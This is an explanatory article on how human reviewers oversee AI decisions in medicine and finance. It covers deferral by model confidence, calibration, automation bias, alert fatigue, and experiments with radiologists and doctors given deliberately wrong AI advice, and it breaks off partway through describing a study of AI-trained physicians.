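# Human review of AI decisions in healthcare and finance: complementarity, deferral and the reviewer's workload

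## What a human reviewer can add to a model, and what reviewing costs

Human review of AI decisions means having a person, called a reviewer or overseer, check, correct or approve what a model produces. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already scored, or a bank analyst decides whether a payment that a model flagged as suspicious is fraudulent. Hospitals, banks and insurers employ reviewers partly because a person may catch a model's mistakes and partly because someone has to answer for the decision. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Human review is common well beyond these sectors. Of 86 deployed AI systems that Pan and colleagues studied, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

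Adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve a model's decisions. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can overrule correct answers, and one who always agrees with it adds the cost of a salary without changing any decisions. Employers hope for complementarity, where the person and the model together do better than either alone. This depends on whether they make different mistakes, and on whether the reviewer sees the cases where review can help while still alert enough to judge them well.

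### Three arrangements

Under full review, a person sees every output, and nothing the model drafts or recommends takes effect until the reviewer accepts or changes it. Formally, a human makes every decision, but how carefully the reviewer can judge each one depends on the time available. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had awarded to 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check them all anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

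Under flagged review, software marks the outputs or cases that look wrong or risky, and a person reviews only those. In a hospital, the flag may be a pop-up that a doctor has to acknowledge before continuing, or a worklist of high-risk patients. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists both among the common ways to present predictions to clinicians. The reviewer decides whether the flag is right and what to do about it. Everything else goes through without review, so the reviewer can't correct errors that the software didn't flag.

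*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in SNAP, the US food-aid programme. It compares staff who review only the cases an AI flags with staff who also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI caught 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone and 25 by adding ordinary reviews. When it caught all of them, the counts were 21 and 27. Adding ordinary reviews to the weaker AI therefore got more jurisdictions to the target than using the stronger AI without them. The detection rates are assumptions, but the mechanism is general, because if nobody reviews any unflagged cases, the errors the AI misses go uncaught.

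Under deferral, the model decides some items itself and passes the rest to a reviewer, whose answer is final. The reviewer may never see the model's answer on those items and has no part in deciding the ones the model keeps. Flagging and deferral are both forms of triage, in which a model's score determines how much human attention each item gets. Under deferral, though, the reviewer has to supply the answer rather than judge whether a flag is justified.

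### The most that a reviewer could add

Suppose the person and the model each answer the same 1,000 items without seeing the other's answers. The model gets 900 right, the person gets 800 right, and both are right on the same 750. That leaves 150 items that only the model gets right, 50 that only the person gets right, and 50 that both get wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
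| Person right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with people checking material relevant to AI oversight. It names the two cells where only one answer is right. The opportunity is the share of items that only the person gets right, here 5%, and the risk is the share that only the model gets right, here 15%.

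Now imagine a perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it. It fails only where both fail, so:

accuracy of the perfect chooser = both right + opportunity + risk

The person alone scores "both right + opportunity", and the model alone scores "both right + risk". Take away the better of those two scores and what remains is the possible gain:

gain over the better source = the smaller of opportunity and risk

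In the example the chooser reaches 75% + 5% + 15% = 95%, which is five points better than the model. The 15% is no use as an improvement, because the model already collects it. Whenever the model is the more accurate of the two, the gain equals the opportunity, and the opportunity can never exceed the model's own error rate. A model that is right 99% of the time leaves even the best reviewer one point to add. (That point may still be worth a great deal, if it consists of missed cancers.)

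Accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine the size of the opportunity. If the errors in the example were statistically independent, the person and the model would both be wrong on 2% of items (10% of 20%), and the person would be right on another 8% where the model is wrong. In fact, both are wrong on 5%. The extra three percentage points, which Shi and colleagues call excess joint error, reduce the opportunity from 8% to 5% of items. Anything that pulls people's answers towards the model's can increase this overlap, even while people's average score rises. An employer who tracks only the average would conclude that the tool was working.

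### Which items to send

No real system has a perfect chooser. If the bank or hospital in the example always used the person's answer, it would pay for 1,000 reviews and reach 80% accuracy, ten percentage points below the model alone. It needs a way to guess, before anyone knows the right answer, which cases are worth having the person judge.

The usual guide to which items need human review is the model's confidence, its estimate of how likely it is to be right. A classifier outputs this as a score. Developers can ask a language model to state a percentage, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If confidence is at or above a chosen threshold, the model's answer stands; otherwise, the item goes to a person. One way to choose the threshold is by capacity, the number of items that reviewers can handle in a given time. If they can handle 200, the threshold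 is set just above the 200th-lowest score.

Suppose the model would get 120 of those 200 right and the person gets 140. The model was right on 900 items overall, so it is right on 780 of the 800 it keeps. With the person's 140, the total is 920, or 92%. This gains two of the five available percentage points, and the person reviews only a fifth of the items.

The reviewer is right on 70% of the deferred items, compared with 82.5% of the items the model kept, since what is hard for a model is often hard for people too. The rule works here only because the model's accuracy drops further, from 97.5% to 60%. Given the table above, the reviewer must have corrected between 30 and 50 of the model's mistakes and replaced between 10 and 30 right answers with wrong ones, for a net gain of 20. The model was also confidently wrong on 20 of the 800 items it kept, so nobody reviews those errors.

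All of this depends on the quality of the confidence scores, which has two aspects that are easy to confuse. One is calibration, which means that the scores match actual accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The common measure is expected calibration error. It is the average gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it.

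Discrimination is how well a model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the standard measure, AUROC, as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often you would win that bet, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

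Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model in the example gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but the scores don't show which answers are wrong, so using them to choose 200 items for review is no better than choosing at random. On average, the model would have got 180 of those items right and the reviewer gets 160, so overall accuracy falls two points to 88%. Earlier in the example, the same reviewer doing the same amount of work raised accuracy by two points.

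A model can also rank items well when its confidence scores are badly calibrated. Halving every score ruins the calibration but leaves the order unchanged, so the same 200 items go to the reviewer. If capacity alone sets the threshold, only the order matters. Calibration matters when the scores are used as probabilities, for instance to compare the model's confidence with the person's, to estimate how many errors will go uncaught, or to weigh the harm of a mistake against the effort of a review.

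*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlations between calibration and discrimination in language models were generally low and sometimes close to zero. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the method that improved calibration most made discrimination worse in most cases, because it reduced the scores to about ten values, which erased the small differences used to separate cases at a threshold.

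Calibration still matters for triage. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested setting aside low-confidence cases from models that predict 25 clinical conditions. The worse the confidence scores were calibrated for patients who had a condition, the less this improved results on the remaining cases, and sometimes it made them worse. Because these patients are a minority, calibration averaged over all patients can look good even when it is poor for them. A hospital would want to check calibration separately for patients who have the condition.

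A buyer who compares AI systems on accuracy alone can miss a difference in how much staff time they need for human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems only 0.3 points apart in accuracy. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### What reviewing does to the reviewer

Real reviewers are less steady than the person in the example, who has so far been 80% accurate at any hour and on any pile of items. Psychologists in human factors, the study of people working with machines, have documented several ways in which checking worsens a reviewer's performance, most of them long before modern AI.

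Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate their effort, timing them on each item, or counting their errors under pressure. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It covers several factors, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Each measure has limits. For example, a reviewer may finish an item quickly because it is easy or because they have stopped reading.

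A lower workload is not always better. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of it, which would explain why operators with almost nothing to do perform badly when something finally happens. Checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, tends to overload people instead. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe overseers who must keep track of an agent's goals, plans and past actions while it produces material faster than they can read it. This is a position paper based on other people's studies, but at 15 seconds an answer, as in the marking exercise, even short texts can soon take more time to check than a reviewer has.

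**The decline of vigilance.** During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Workload Transition* recounts that they missed more and more signals as the watch went on, although they were trained and had strong reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In laboratory work published in 1948, he found that detection had clearly fallen after the first half hour. The review *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that he could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay special attention did nothing. This is a problem for any organisation whose main safeguard is an instruction to check carefully.

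Researchers still disagree, after 75 years, about why the decline happens. A tired observer may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or may demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate add that the observer may have lost focus for a while, and that this would look much like a mixture of the first two effects in the data.

People who work with AI describe something similar. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) often deliberately checked less when time was short or the stakes seemed low. Others checked less without noticing at the time. Some kept actively interacting with the AI without thinking about the content, so a log of clicks and replies is poor evidence that anyone was reviewing.

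**The rare-target effect.** People miss things more often when those things are rare. Radiologists first raised the concern, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues then established the effect in visual search experiments. In a mock baggage-screening task, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Targets are even rarer in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites studies that found it even in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

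The cause may partly be the same wandering attention that affects people on long watches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most of the misses at low prevalence to mind wandering.

Adding more reviewers can increase the number of missed cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label images for AI systems. In one of its experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduces errors, but at this prevalence it increased the misses. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote is more likely to miss it than one person alone. For example, if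 each person misses 60% of targets, three people voting independently would miss about 65%.

In the 1,000-item example, a reviewer who checks everything encounters a model error in 10% of items. If the reviewer gets only the 200 items the model is least confident about, 80 of them, or 40%, contain errors. If the effect carries over from images to model errors, the threshold rule would make the reviewer better at spotting errors as well as saving time. Full review should also get harder as the model improves, because its mistakes become rarer.

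**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without a computer aid in a simulated flight task. They separated errors of omission, where people miss an event because the aid didn't prompt them, from errors of commission, where people follow the aid against better evidence.

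*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one such experiment. Eighty students each handled 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had an aid that was 94% reliable, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. On six events the aid gave no instruction. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On another six the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average.

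The students obeyed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at only about 81%, so blind faith does not explain their behavior. They also did better overall than the students without an aid, with about 89 correct responses against 84. But the aid badly hurt their performance on the events where a human check was worth having, and the opportunity figure is meant to show this pattern. The aid did not make the work feel easier either, since both groups gave similar ratings for effort and difficulty.

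In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and add Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for when they must step in. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. Without a comparison group reading human drafts, it is hard to say how many of the misses were due to automation bias rather than ordinary haste.

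**Alert fatigue.** Flagged review can fail when reviewers get too many false alarms. Designers of alarms usually fear a missed emergency more than a false alarm, so they set the threshold low, and most of the alarms turn out to be false. People then respond more slowly or stop responding. This is called the cry-wolf effect, a name that goes back to Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is about false alarms and the loss of credibility. In medicine, the habit of dismissing warnings after receiving too many of little use is called alert fatigue. A 2006 review found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, so the override rate reflects unhelpful alerts at least as much as any failing by clinicians.

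People may ignore alerts because they have too much to sort through, or because they get used to a particular alert and stop noticing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, covering more than 1.2 million reminders. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Repeated reminders for the same patient lowered acceptance further. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians did not become less responsive to new reminders over the following months. These results favour the first explanation and suggest that cutting useless alerts would help more than reducing the number of patients each clinician sees, though a study of records cannot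 prove causation.

AI alerts appear to have the same problem. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed nurses at a single hospital and found that those with more alert fatigue more often intended to override the AI. The link was modest, and fewer than one in five of the nurses had received structured exposure to the tools.

AI can also reduce the number of alerts clinicians review. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* followed 445 patients with implanted heart monitors. Clinicians reviewed 4,261 alerts before an AI filter went live and 2,509 afterwards, a drop of 41%. The filter caused only part of this drop, by suppressing 1,007 (29%) of the 3,516 alerts that would otherwise have come through. The rest occurred because the monitors sent fewer alerts in the second period.

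## Experts who see the model's answer on every case

The usual way to combine a person with a model is to show the person the model's answer and let them make the final decision. In the 1,000-item example, a person who always knew which answer to believe would beat the model by five percentage points. Real reviewers have to guess, and in published experiments they have, on average, done worse than either the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

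### What more than a hundred experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled these experiments in a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, each reporting an original experiment that measured how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together. These papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because one experiment may test several set-ups or score them in several ways.

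The researchers measured effect sizes with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which puts experiments with different scoring on one scale. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. So the AI usually helped people, but letting the stronger of the two work alone would have produced even better scores. The 0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favoured studies showing a gain over people alone. They found no such signs for the 0.23 loss.

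About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as reviewers of scans, loans and insurance claims do. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives medical diagnosis and spotting deepfakes as examples. In these tasks, the human and AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a summary or making an image, they scored 0.19 above it. That gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation goes better because the person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most decision tasks both do the whole job and the person then picks an answer.

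Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One of the included papers shows both outcomes, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

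If people and the AI made errors independently, someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. That would leave room to beat the AI on both tasks, but people using the AI did so only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. Employers have most reason to buy a model when it is more accurate than their staff, but if this hypothesis is right, those staff would be worse at telling when to overrule it.

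Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's answer and displaying its confidence, made no significant difference on average. Only three of the experiments assigned some parts of the work to people and others to the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial loss.

All of these experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used older kinds of AI. The loss may also have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

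Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, and the system reruns as new studies appear. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, the 0.35 gap shrinks to 0.20.

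Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so more than nine-tenths of this newer evidence cannot show whether the person improved on the AI's performance. The researchers also checked the agents' work on a sample of just 30 papers at each stage. Still, findings from two largely separate bodies of research now point in the same direction.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

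A meta-analysis that mixes doctors, students and online workers is of little use for explaining why experts fail to benefit from a good model. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that looked for the reason among 227 professional radiologists. They read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

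The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays that gives a probability for each of several conditions. It does not use the patient's clinical history. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. Many such conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

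The AI alone had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its predictions and the radiologists' would have reached 0.88. When they could see the AI's predictions, the radiologists moved their own estimates 18% of the way towards them, but their average accuracy did not improve. They also took about 4% longer, on a task that averaged 2.8 minutes per patient. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4%.

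The average effect was zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. More information would not make a perfect reasoner less accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues therefore modeled how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own view, and inferred two errors.

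One error is giving the AI too little weight. The model works in odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In logarithms, the best-fitting version is:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

A perfect reasoner would give both a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks the probability of a condition is 50%, and the AI's prediction ought to multiply the odds by four. The probability should rise to 80%, but with a weight of 0.26 it rises to only 59%. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of the automation bias that Skitka's students showed.

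If radiologists only gave the AI's advice too little weight, they would benefit less from it but still move in the right direction. The harm comes from treating the AI as an independent second opinion when both have looked at the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is above the usual 10%, the radiologist takes it as support and becomes more confident. But the AI was responding to the same patch. If it normally gives a higher figure for patches that look this suspicious, 30% should make the radiologist less confident.

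This mistake would push a radiologist the wrong way in about 22% of assessments, and the AI did make radiologists less accurate on those. It made them much more accurate on another 25% and slightly less accurate on the rest, so the effects cancelled out. The two errors are an inference from the best-fitting model, and the researchers had not preregistered that analysis.

### The argument for dividing the cases

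Agarwal and colleagues argue from these results that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. When the AI predicts with high confidence that a condition is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees the prediction and gives it too little weight. When the AI's prediction is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, but they do worse if they see its prediction. Seeing the prediction does not save radiologists time either.

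They calculated the best way to divide airspace opacity cases between radiologists and the AI, assuming each radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI, and the AI should decide the rest alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI.

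Nobody in the experiment worked under this system, though breast-screening researchers have tried divided reading on real patients. The calculation also treats each condition separately. A real X-ray may be clearly free of opacity but doubtful for the heart, so a radiologist would still have to open it, and the saving would be smaller. The AI gave few X-rays a probability above 80%, so the evidence for leaving cases to it comes mostly from those it judged clear. No one would read the clinical history for those cases, which is the information that did help.

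In *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta simulated the same idea on a different task, using data from a 2019 experiment in which online workers sorted 100 pictures into categories and the AI got 77 right. Compared with one unaided person per picture, leaving everything to the AI raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, showing people its advice on every picture raised it by 11.7, and dividing the pictures between people and the AI raised it by 19.5.

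Much of that gain depended on how people used the time they saved. The AI took the 64 pictures it was surest about, one person with its advice judged each of the next 16, and small groups of people judged each of the hardest 20. A hospital that used the saved time to employ fewer radiologists would not get the full gain. The gain also vanished where people struggled with the same pictures as the AI. Dividing those pictures between people and the AI raised accuracy by 9.1 points, slightly less than the 9.4 from using the AI alone.

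The most direct test is *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), by two of the radiology researchers and a colleague. They asked American adults online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with GPT-4o as the AI. They used a first experiment with 1,501 people to work out which statements to leave to the AI, then tested the arrangements in a second experiment with new participants and 80,000 judgements.

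| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

In the best arrangement, people judged only statements that the AI gave a 33% to 69% chance of being true. This cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's estimate on those statements added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, whereas in the radiology experiment seeing an uncertain prediction did harm. The benefit of this arrangement came from not having people judge statements about which the AI was confident.

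The table also shows a limit to the argument. If the law or an employer had required a person to decide every case, hiding the AI's estimate would have lowered these fact-checkers' accuracy by more than three points. The advantage of dividing cases between people and the AI also may not last as models improve. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, in place of GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

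### Can training or design remove the errors?

The case against giving radiologists AI assistance holds only if they keep making the same mistakes. Some obvious remedies failed in the radiology experiment. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 example cases with the AI's output, learned how accurate it was and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference.

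Asking people to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer may not be enough either. The estimates of the two errors come from radiologists who read the same cases with and without the AI, and 35 of the radiologists always read the cases without it first. The experiment did not test longer training or months of practice with the same tool.

The fact-checkers also received feedback, seeing the right answer beside their own and the AI's after every statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, but still gave confident AI estimates too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own judgement rather than to distrust of the AI. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

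In fact-checking, even perfect reasoning might have gained little over dividing the work. A statistical classifier that made the best use of both people's and the AI's estimates reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for the best division. The argument for dividing the work therefore doesn't depend much on whether people can learn to reason better, though it does for X-rays, where the model of the radiologists' reasoning implies large gains from correcting that reasoning.

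Radiologists may be able to improve. The AI had no effect on average, but 48% of them did better with it. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. But Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found in the same data that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. This fits the overconfidence among the fact-checkers and suggests training radiologists to judge their own accuracy, though a correlation can't show that such training would work.

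In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring proposed changing the AI instead, by training models to focus on information that people are not already using. The AI would then be closer to the independent second opinion that radiologists assume it is. It might be less accurate on its own but more useful to a radiologist. He offered this as a direction for research and gave no results.

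Evidence on simpler design changes is mixed. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, a link that did not appear in the 2024 one. Dividing tasks between people and AI was also associated with better results, including when compared with the better of the two working alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons are exploratory and do not establish causes.

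The strongest sign that radiologists' habits can change comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). The study covered nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that introduced an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while patient mortality did not change.

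Experts' reluctance to follow the AI is not fixed if it can shrink this much in two years, so a division of cases based on their first encounters with a tool could soon be out of date. Greater agreement with the AI does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have checked less carefully as their workload grew. Mortality is too insensitive a measure to distinguish these explanations, since many diagnostic errors do not kill anyone. Trials that deliberately give doctors wrong advice test this more directly.

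## Doctors supervising a model that gives wrong answers

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people an AI that got worse as they worked with it, and recorded how often they still reached the right answer.

The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors working under supervision and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal, while an AI suggested an answer for each one. The researchers told participants that the AI had scored 96% in validation tests, but had edited its suggestions by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture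 of a different heartbeat, as an extra clue that the system had broken.

With the AI's suggestions, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last, where chance is 50%. Half of the participants also gave an answer before seeing the AI's, which provides an unassisted baseline. That baseline did not change significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness and harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline. From the second block on, participants' accuracy with the AI was below the baseline.

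After working through ten cases in a row on which the AI was wrong, only six of the 48 doctors (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants scored 81%, below the AI's 90%. In the later blocks they beat the AI by overruling some of its mistakes, but did worse than people working without it. Complementarity would require doing better than both the AI alone and the person alone, which the participants never did. For a hospital whose doctors used to work unaided, the comparison with the person alone matters most, because if doctors do worse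 with the AI than without it, patients were better off before it arrived.

### Why judging first did not help

The half who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion were assigned to cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers record their own judgement first. It is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people start from the AI's answer and adjust it too little. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. Three months before the heartbeat results appeared, Mitchell and colleagues recommended it for people overseeing AI agents.

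Judging first did not improve accuracy in this experiment. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap could be due to chance and is not strong evidence that judging first lowered accuracy.

In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one, so every switch to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Anyone who stuck to their first answer would have kept their unassisted score. Cognitive forcing gave these participants an independent opinion, but it failed when that opinion conflicted with the AI's, because it didn't help them decide which to believe.

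They seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unassisted answers fell over the experiment, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence had dropped significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to blame their own hearing when they disagreed with the AI, but they call this explanation tentative because the analysis was exploratory.

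Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may still be worth the time for other reasons. It keeps doctors practising their own judgement, and it leaves a record of what they thought before the AI influenced them. A hospital could also use that record to find cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed and send them to a second doctor, though this experiment did not test that.

### Experience, training and wrong advice

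Many of the people listening to heartbeats were students, and nearly half reported no professional experience. *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment on breast scans, shows how far seniority protects against bad advice. Sánchez (2026) gives its results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a newly developed AI had produced these suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

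| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each drop may reflect the benefit of correct suggestions, because the comparison is with correct AI advice rather than no advice. Even so, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

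The gap between the newest and most senior radiologists was under three points when the AI was right, but more than 25 points when it was wrong. Reviewers can correct the AI only on the scans it gets wrong, so a hospital that measured its radiologists with a reliable AI might mistakenly conclude that it could do without its senior staff.

In Skitka's terms, an AI's wrong suggestions lead to errors of commission, and its failure to flag something can cause errors of omission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study had only ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result counts against any scheme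 that relies on a person to catch what the AI misses.

Doctors may be no more easily misled by an AI than by a human expert. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), which Sánchez also reports, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

Training doctors to use AI is another possible defence. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors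 into the recommendations for three of the cases.

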